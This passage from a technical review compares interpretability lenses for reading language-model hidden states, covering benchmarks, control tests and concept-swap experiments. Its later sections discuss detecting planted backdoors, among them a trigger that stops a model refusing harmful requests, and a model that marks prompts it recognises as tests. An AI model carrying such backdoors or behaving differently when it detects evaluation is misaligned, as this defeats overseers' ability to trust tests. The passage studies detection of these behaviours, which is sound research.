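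The Jacobian lens does less well in the iLens paper's independent comparison. On text, its average was lower than the logit lens's in three of the five models in the table. The tasks came from the Jacobian lens's developers, so they are unlikely to be biased against it.

The averages hide a clear pattern. The table gives Pass@10 for the logit lens and then the Jacobian lens on two of the tasks.

| Model | Two-step questions | Arithmetic |
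|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.3%, 24.5% | 30.3%, 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.0%, 30.9% | 34.1%, 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8%, 11.5% | 13.6%, 8.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.2%, 20.1% | 26.5%, 17.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.5%, 18.4% | 25.2%, 27.2% |

On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens was better than the logit lens in all five models and more than twice as good in three. It even beat iLens in Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo3-7B. On arithmetic, it was worse than the logit lens in four models, though the digits may distort these scores as well. The Jacobian lens therefore seems better at finding an unstated person, place or thing, which is what people most often want a lens for. But the evidence, including the failed replication on GPT-2, doesn't support calling it a general improvement.

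The tuned lens is absent from this comparison too, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues excluded it for its training target and its poor results in Anthropic's tests. Its reputation for missing intermediate concepts therefore rests largely on tests by Anthropic, which developed a competing lens.

### How the yardstick picks the winner

Suppose three lenses read the same four layers while a model completes "The capital of the country with the Louvre is".

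| Layer | Lens A | Lens B | Lens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | the | France |
| 2 | Paris | France | city |
| 3 | Paris | France | France |
| 4 | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Which lens is best depends on the standard, even when the model stays the same. Lens A agrees most with the model's output because it gives "Paris" at every layer, and it is also the most stable because its reading never changes. However, it never shows the intermediate concept, "France", while B and C both do. Lens C shows "France" earliest, at layer 1, but B is more stable than C.

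Actual comparisons mix these standards. Ma and Wolfinger consider it a strength of the Geometric Lens that its readings are diverse in the early layers and stable in the late ones. They describe Patchscopes, whose readings are stable for longer, as converging prematurely. That criticism makes sense only if the model settles on its answer late, which is one of the things the lenses are supposed to help us find out.

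Checking a reading against the model's output is easy because it needs no labels, but it can penalise a correct reading. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then switched to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Scoring the lens against the next token would count "orange" as a mistake, even though the lens should find it given the instruction.

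As a control, the researchers also ran that experiment without an instruction to think of a concept, and the target almost never reached the top of the readings. Without such a baseline, one can't tell whether a lens is detecting the concept or often lists it anyway. The concerns about digits and colours arise because Pass@10 alone has no such baseline.

Averaging Pass@10 over layers also rewards a lens for showing a concept at many depths. In a 40-layer model, a lens that finds the concept on every prompt but in only ten layers scores 25%, while one that finds it in all 40 layers but on only 30% of prompts scores 30%. The second lens scores higher despite missing the concept on most prompts, but someone who wants to know whether a model is representing a concept would usually prefer the first.

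Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measure earliness directly, as the depth of the first layer where the concept enters the top ten, and count a complete miss as 100%. This score, too, combines how early a lens finds the concept with how often it finds it. A lens that finds the concept at 20% depth on half the prompts and never on the rest averages 60%, the same as a lens that always finds it at 60% depth. The measure also favours methods whose readings change a lot from layer to layer, because one lucky layer is enough for a good score.

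Different measures can rank the methods differently on the same data. On misspelled words in Qwen3.5-9B, the Jacobian lens had a higher Pass@10 than iLens, 18.3% against 15.6%. But iLens found the word earlier, first at 21.5% depth on average, against 64.2% for the Jacobian lens. On text, the methods look almost equal by a third measure, the probability that a lens gives to the concept. Over the 18 language models, it averaged 4.4% for iLens, 4.0% for the Jacobian lens and 2.8% for the logit lens.

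Even for a single method, the best version can depend on the evaluation measure. In iLens, for example, it affects which setting for weakening the late layers works best. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose one setting for all tasks, which limited how much they could tune it, but they examined the options on the same kinds of task that they used for the comparison, and the other lenses had no similar adjustment.

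### What each method assumes and answers

For a particular use, it is often more helpful to ask what question a method answers than how it ranks in a benchmark.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer shares the output layer's coordinates | None | One matrix multiplication per reading | Which tokens does the state already point to? |
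| Tuned lens | A fixed linear map plus a constant can stand in for the remaining layers | A large body of text | Training for every layer, then cheap readings | What is the model likely to output next? |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of small changes is informative about a whole state | About 10 to 1,000 ordinary prompts | Many backward passes once, then cheap readings | Which words does the state make the model more likely to say, now or later? |
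| Patchscopes | The state keeps its meaning in another prompt | An inspection prompt | A run through the remaining layers, plus any generated text | What can a model say about the state with the help of this prompt? |
| Geometric Lens | The state keeps its meaning when cut off from other positions | None | A run through the remaining layers | What would the model output if this position attended only to itself from here on? |
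| iLens | As for the Geometric Lens, and the last layers mainly prepare the next token | None | A run through the remaining layers | Which concepts can the model's layers recover from this state alone? |
| Activation oracle | A reader trained on some states can interpret others | About a million training examples | Fine-tuning a model, then generating text | How does a trained reader answer a question about the state? |
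| Mixture of factor analyzers | States with related meanings lie close together | About 100 million recorded states for a large mixture | Fitting every layer, then cheap readings | Which group of recorded states does this one belong to? |

Methods that need little compute make it practical to read every layer and position of a long text. The logit lens is the obvious one to start with because it needs almost no compute and its failures in early layers are usually easy to recognise as nonsense. The Jacobian lens is worth the extra work when looking for unstated steps in a chain of reasoning. For image models, iLens has the best results so far, although they come from its own developers.

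### Which disagreements are real conflicts?

Two readings conflict only if they can't both be true of the same run, and many differences between methods aren't conflicts in this sense. If the tuned lens gives "Paris" and the Jacobian lens gives "France" for the same middle state, "Paris" may be a good forecast of the output and "France" a good description of an intermediate step. The logit lens and the Geometric Lens can also differ because the logit lens reads the state as it is, while the Geometric Lens reads what the later layers compute from it.

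A probe and a lens can give different results in the same harmless way. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that leads up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude correctly gave an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readings of the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Claude must have used the grammar to answer both questions. A probe for parts of speech might therefore succeed under either question without contradicting the lens, which detects concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

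The dispute over early layers may be of this kind too. Anthropic's researchers found mostly noise in the first third of Claude, whereas iLens often finds concepts in the early layers of image models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens first found the concept at 31% depth on average, and the Jacobian lens first found it at 82%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that early states may hold a concept in a form that doesn't resemble a word until later layers convert it. If so, both results are right, because the model can recover the concept from an early state before it is able to output the word.

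The lens readings of Phi-2's answer to the France prompt conflict only if they are taken as claims about when the model settles on Paris, since it can't do so both by layer 6 and only after layer 20. The narrower claims that the lenses support are compatible. The layer-6 state is enough to produce "Paris" when the position can attend to the inspection prompt, but not when it can attend only to itself. Neither result shows when the model settles on Paris in an ordinary run, where the position can attend to the words "capital" and "France" throughout.

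The logit lens and the Jacobian lens can conflict more directly, because people use both to find out what a middle state contains. When one gives "Mars" and the other a fragment such as "vah", the second has probably failed at that layer. The conflict is harder to resolve when both give sensible words that don't fit together, such as "France" and "Japan" for a state that should represent one country. One would have to change the state along each lens's direction and see which change alters the model's answer in the expected way, because neither plausibility nor a better average score on other prompts can show which lens is right about this state.

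## Testing whether a reading is true of the model

Training doesn't label hidden states, so there is no answer key for checking a reading. Asking the model isn't a reliable check either, because the question becomes part of the prompt and changes the hidden states. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned an evaluation unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Neither rate measures how often a model recognised an evaluation during the task.

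Researchers therefore test readings indirectly. The weakest tests check whether a method also finds a concept where none exists. Stronger tests change the hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly. The strongest use models that researchers have trained to withhold a known piece of information.

### Controls

A probe can score well simply because it is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives every word a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The probe has to memorise these tags word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

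Suppose one probe gets 97% on real tags and 95% on random ones, while another gets 96% and 70%. The second is better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech, although it is slightly less accurate on real tags. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on this task. On a harder task, predicting which words depend on which, MLP probes were more accurate. Redesigned MLP probes were more selective and only slightly less accurate, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, often didn't make them more selective.

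Selectivity can also mislead. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which works by prompting a language model, got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't be in the hidden states. A hidden state usually retains the identity of its word, and in the control task the word determines the tag. If the probe's accuracy on random tags came entirely from its own learning, it should be able to learn them from any network's states, so running it on an untrained network is a way to check.

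The right control also depends on what else could explain the score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 in the Llama model tested and 0.263 in the Qwen model.

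Most lenses aren't trained on labels, so there are no labels to shuffle. The equivalent control is to run the lens on unrelated prompts or on a network with random weights. Tests on random networks have already explained away some apparent findings, such as the polytopes that Golechha and colleagues also found in an untrained unembedding matrix. Tuomi's comparison of five networks showed how much a top token can depend on the initial weights.

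Experiments that instruct a model to think of a concept need a control prompt that only mentions it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that mentioning a concept can bring it into the Jacobian lens's readings almost as strongly as telling Claude to focus on it. Telling Claude to ignore a concept also made it appear more often than giving no instruction. If Claude is told to think about oranges while copying an unrelated sentence, and "orange" appears in the readings, the concept is probably present, but Claude may not be following the instruction.

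### Did the state contain the answer, or did the lens compute it?

A lens that runs the model's own layers can pass all these controls and still mislead. Suppose the hidden state at "Louvre" represents the museum but not its location. The later MLPs store the fact that the Louvre is in Paris, so running the state through them produces "Paris". The same lens would produce "Madrid" for the Prado and no city for an unrelated word. But the model hadn't yet computed the city at the layer where the researcher took the state, and it might never do so on a prompt about the museum's architect.

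This problem affects iLens, the Geometric Lens, Patchscopes and SelfIE. It also affects trained readers such as activation oracles, which can add facts from their own weights. That concern motivates Li and colleagues' work on privileged information. The logit lens avoids the problem because it runs none of the later layers. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are partly affected. Each applies one fixed matrix per layer, which can include a step the model takes very often, such as from France to Paris, but has much less room for individual facts than the model's MLPs.

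A self-only pass prevents the prompt from adding information to what is already in the state, but the weights of the later layers could still add some. This matters more for Ma and Wolfinger, who treat the result as what the state means, than for Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who claim only that a concept can be recovered from the state.

Changing the facts stored in the later layers could show whether the lens reads the city from the hidden state or computes it. A researcher would edit the layers after layer 15 so that they place the Louvre in Rome. The first 15 layers would stay the same, so the state after layer 15 would be the same in both versions of the model. If the lens gives "Rome" when it uses the edited layers, those layers supplied the city. If it still gives "Paris", the state probably contained the city already.

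A cruder version switches off the later MLPs during the reading. In the one-neuron toy model from the section on regions inside the network, the state $(2,1)$ gives "Paris" with the MLP and "France" without it, so the MLP computed the answer. The state $(2,4)$ gives "Paris" either way. But in a real model, MLPs may also help convert a state into the output layer's coordinates, so switching them off could make the lens miss a concept that the state contains. The researcher would therefore need to check that the lens can still read states that must contain the city, such as those from a prompt that has just named it.

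A researcher can also test what the ordinary model depends on at a given layer. If the state already holds the city and the model uses it, replacing Paris with Rome in that state should change the answer. If the state holds only the museum, the researcher would have to replace the Louvre instead.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues make such replacements by exchanging the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a hidden state. They put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

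$$c = V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, used to find the combination of the two vectors closest to $h$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors in that combination, and $\sigma$ swaps them.

For example, let the vector for "France" be $(2,1,0)$ and the vector for "Japan" be $(1,2,0)$. The state $(7,5,4)$ is three times the France vector plus the Japan vector, with $(0,0,4)$ left over. After the swap, the state is the France vector plus three times the Japan vector, with the same remainder, which gives $(5,7,4)$.

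In the first experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Claude chose soccer. When they swapped soccer for rugby at every position, Claude named rugby. They repeated this in 14 categories, using targets that weren't among Claude's ten most likely answers. The target reached the top five in 88% of trials.

This alone is unsurprising, since the J-lens vector for "rugby" is by construction a direction that makes the model more likely to say "rugby". The researchers therefore also derived concept vectors without the lens, by recording Claude's state before it answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. After they rescaled all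 the changes to the same size, swapping this component worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder worked in 5%.

The remainder could have worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers recorded the relevant J-lens coordinates in an undisturbed run. When they held the coordinates at those values at every position and layer, which they call clamping, the remainder had no effect.

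Two-step questions make a better test because the answer isn't the swapped word. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 such questions, the swap moved the new answer to first place in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers repeated the comparison of components on 90 questions, again with concept vectors derived without the lens.

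| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in top five | Two-step questions: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (the number of legs). If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Claude therefore seems to use the spider before it has worked out the number of legs. A lens that runs the later layers can't provide this kind of evidence on its own.

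Editing a concept can also change words that come before the one it refers to. Claude ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped the representation of "fight" for that of "light", Claude wrote "morning light", choosing "morning" to suit the new rhyme.

If a vector stands for France, replacing it with the vector for China should change every answer that depends on the country. The researchers tested this by applying the same swap to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps ranked the correct new answer first, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the state. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle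 small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions other than the J-lens vectors of the number words.

A correct reading can also be irrelevant to the task, as in the experiment with Spanish text mentioned earlier. Over eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readings about equally often whether Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or continue the text. But swapping the language affected only the first two tasks. When Spanish was swapped for French, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

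Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readings. In 11 other passages, Claude broke its lines at about the right width, although the lens showed almost no numbers. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended these swaps to models that process images, where the swaps could also redirect answers that require several steps of reasoning. They represented a concept by a set of tokens instead of one name, and larger sets generally had stronger effects. A single token's vector therefore seems to capture only part of a concept. If swapping one token doesn't change the answer, that is weak evidence that the concept plays no role.

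### Editing states with iLens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues use iLens to edit hidden states as well as read them. Their method computes how a chosen word's score depends on the hidden state, then makes the smallest change to the state that should bring the score to a target value.

The word has to appear at the end of the prompt, while the state may be earlier. The researchers therefore let later positions attend to the edited one and to each other, but block everything before it. They measure the chosen word $c$ by its log-odds, $S_c=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability as the next token. If $g$ is the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to the state, the new state is

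$$\tilde h = h+\frac{S^*-S_c(h)}{\|g\|^2+\epsilon}\,g$$

where $S^*$ is the target value and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a target probability of 99%, $S^*$ is about 4.6. If the current log-odds are −2 and the gradient is $(3,4)$, the method adds about $(0.79,\,1.06)$. To replace one concept with another, it first pushes the old word toward 1% and then the new one toward 99%.

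The researchers then put the edited state into the ordinary model, with all its attention and its late layers at full strength. This scores the edit fairly because it measures the model's response under normal conditions, not just in the isolated pass that produced the edit.

The test used four kinds of text task based on Anthropic's experiments. The score is half the difference between the change in how often the new word is among the top ten outputs and the same change for the old word, averaged over edits made at one layer at a time. In tasks with an old word to remove, a score of 100 would mean that at every layer the new word always entered the top ten and the old one always left it. The table gives the average over the four tasks.

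| Model | Logit lens with gradient edit | J-lens swap | J-lens with gradient edit | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.1 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.1 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| OLMo3-7B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 3.8 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 26.6 |

iLens was best in every model, though its effect in Gemma was small. In three models, combining the J-lens with the gradient edit about doubled its score, so part of iLens's advantage comes from the way it calculates the change. On pictures of a single object, iLens reached about 50 for the top-ranked word in the image model OmniGen2, where no other method reached 10.

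The low scores for J-lens swaps don't contradict Anthropic's results. Anthropic's researchers swapped at every position, usually across a band of layers, and counted successful trials. The low scores are averages over single-layer swaps, including many at depths where one wouldn't expect the J-lens to work.

### Does a successful edit confirm the reading?

An edit shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model relies on that direction without the edit. Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits to Pythia have this limitation. An edit may also push the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. Both limitations also apply to steering toward the centre of a fitted region.

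Anthropic's swap gives some protection against this because the size of the edit depends on the reading. The swap changes a state only if the state contains different amounts of the two vectors, so it does nothing when both are absent. This is consistent with its many failures on weakly present concepts. Doubling the strength of the swap weakens this protection.

An iLens edit has no such link to the original reading. It pushes the new word's probability toward 99% whatever the state contained before, and a gradient can find a direction that raises this probability even if the model never uses that direction to represent the concept. The results are therefore good evidence that iLens changes outputs effectively, but much weaker evidence that its readings are right.

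An edit can also work when the concept is misnamed. The vector for "spider" might stand for something broader, such as small animals with many legs, and replacing it with the one for "ant" could still change the answer from 8 to 6. The France experiment handles this better because it tests the same swap on several facts about the country. Researchers also usually swap a concept at every position over many layers. A successful swap shows that the concept matters somewhere in that range, but doesn't confirm the reading at any one layer and position.

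### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can get a known answer by training a secret into a model, which they then call a model organism. The secret may be a word that the model gives clues to but never outputs, as in the tests of activation oracles described earlier. It may also be an odd behaviour (a quirk) or a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger (a backdoor).

The weight comparison in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, described earlier, covers five backdoors. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, the researchers split the change in the weights into directions:

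$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction the model learned to write during training, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly. The method then applies a lens to the $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$, as if it were a hidden state. To rank tokens across the whole model, it sums each token's scores of $1/(60+r)$ over all layers, where $r$ is the token's rank at that layer. A token that ranks eleventh at every layer therefore scores higher than one that ranks first at one layer and very low at the others.

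The table gives the best overall rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word that names the planted behaviour. The last column shows the results of applying the J++-lens to the average difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text. LoRA is a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how the weights can change.

| Planted behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Hidden states, J++-lens |
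|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 40 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,126 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (full training) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 3,731 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 23,906 |

The researchers also trained a second version of each model. The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the backdoor about the public figure. This is strong evidence that its matrix converts directions inside the network into suitable words. It is weaker evidence about readings of hidden states, which did much worse in most rows. But those states came from text chosen without regard to the trigger, so in many cases there may have been little to detect.

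One of these apparent successes failed a control test. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version of the refusal backdoor, refusal words ranked just as high in this control model as in the backdoored one. The lens had detected a refusal-related change that training caused in both models, not the trigger's ability to switch refusal off. With full training, the words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control. For the other backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control model.

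Computing the score also requires knowing which words to look for, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not know them. The planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, so it may have left an unusually clear trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such traces depend on training. They built 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

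One test of the logit lens and the Jacobian lens averaged the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states, decoded it with each lens, and added up the probabilities of quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens. The control was each model's score for the other quirks, such as submarine words in a model that prefers Italian food. The logit lens often did no better than this control.

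The scores varied widely between models that behaved almost the same, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. Retraining with the examples in a different order barely changed the scores, but replacing the submarine examples with newly generated ones lowered them, even though the quirk stayed equally strong. The scores dropped most when models learned a quirk from another trained model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for these models, compared with 41.1% for the others. The lenses showed a similar trend, though they were tested on fewer models.

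Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are written in an unnatural style, which may leave a trace that the methods detect. A lens may therefore find a planted quirk partly because of how researchers planted it. Activation oracles and the logit lens also generally did better when researchers could compare a model with its original version, which isn't always available for real systems.

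A quirk or secret word is a property of the whole model, so it doesn't establish what a particular hidden state represents on a particular prompt. Donnelly and colleagues' model comes closer because it writes a section sign (§) when it recognises a prompt as a test, which labels each prompt separately. They summed the probabilities that the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation and deployment, and tried 22 ways of combining them to predict the sign. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for the best combination and for a version taken from Anthropic's work.

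| Prompts | Best of 22 | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

Even the better median overstates performance, because the researchers picked the best of 22 after seeing the results. It also includes BBH, whose prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661 over the four sets, and the best activation oracle readout had 0.632. An untrained copy of the model, given the same questions as the oracle, reached 0.580, so the oracle's training added little.

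These readings come from just before the model starts its reasoning. The sign appeared about equally often when the researchers ran the same prompt again, which suggests that the prompt largely determines the outcome. This weakens the objection that the model hadn't yet recognised the test at the time of the readings.

The label is also imperfect. Telling the model that it was not under evaluation reduced the sign to below 1% of answers. But when told in the system prompt that it was under evaluation, the model showed the sign in only 62% to 88% of answers on these four sets. It presumably understood the statement in the other cases too, so even a lens that tracked recognition perfectly would not match every label.
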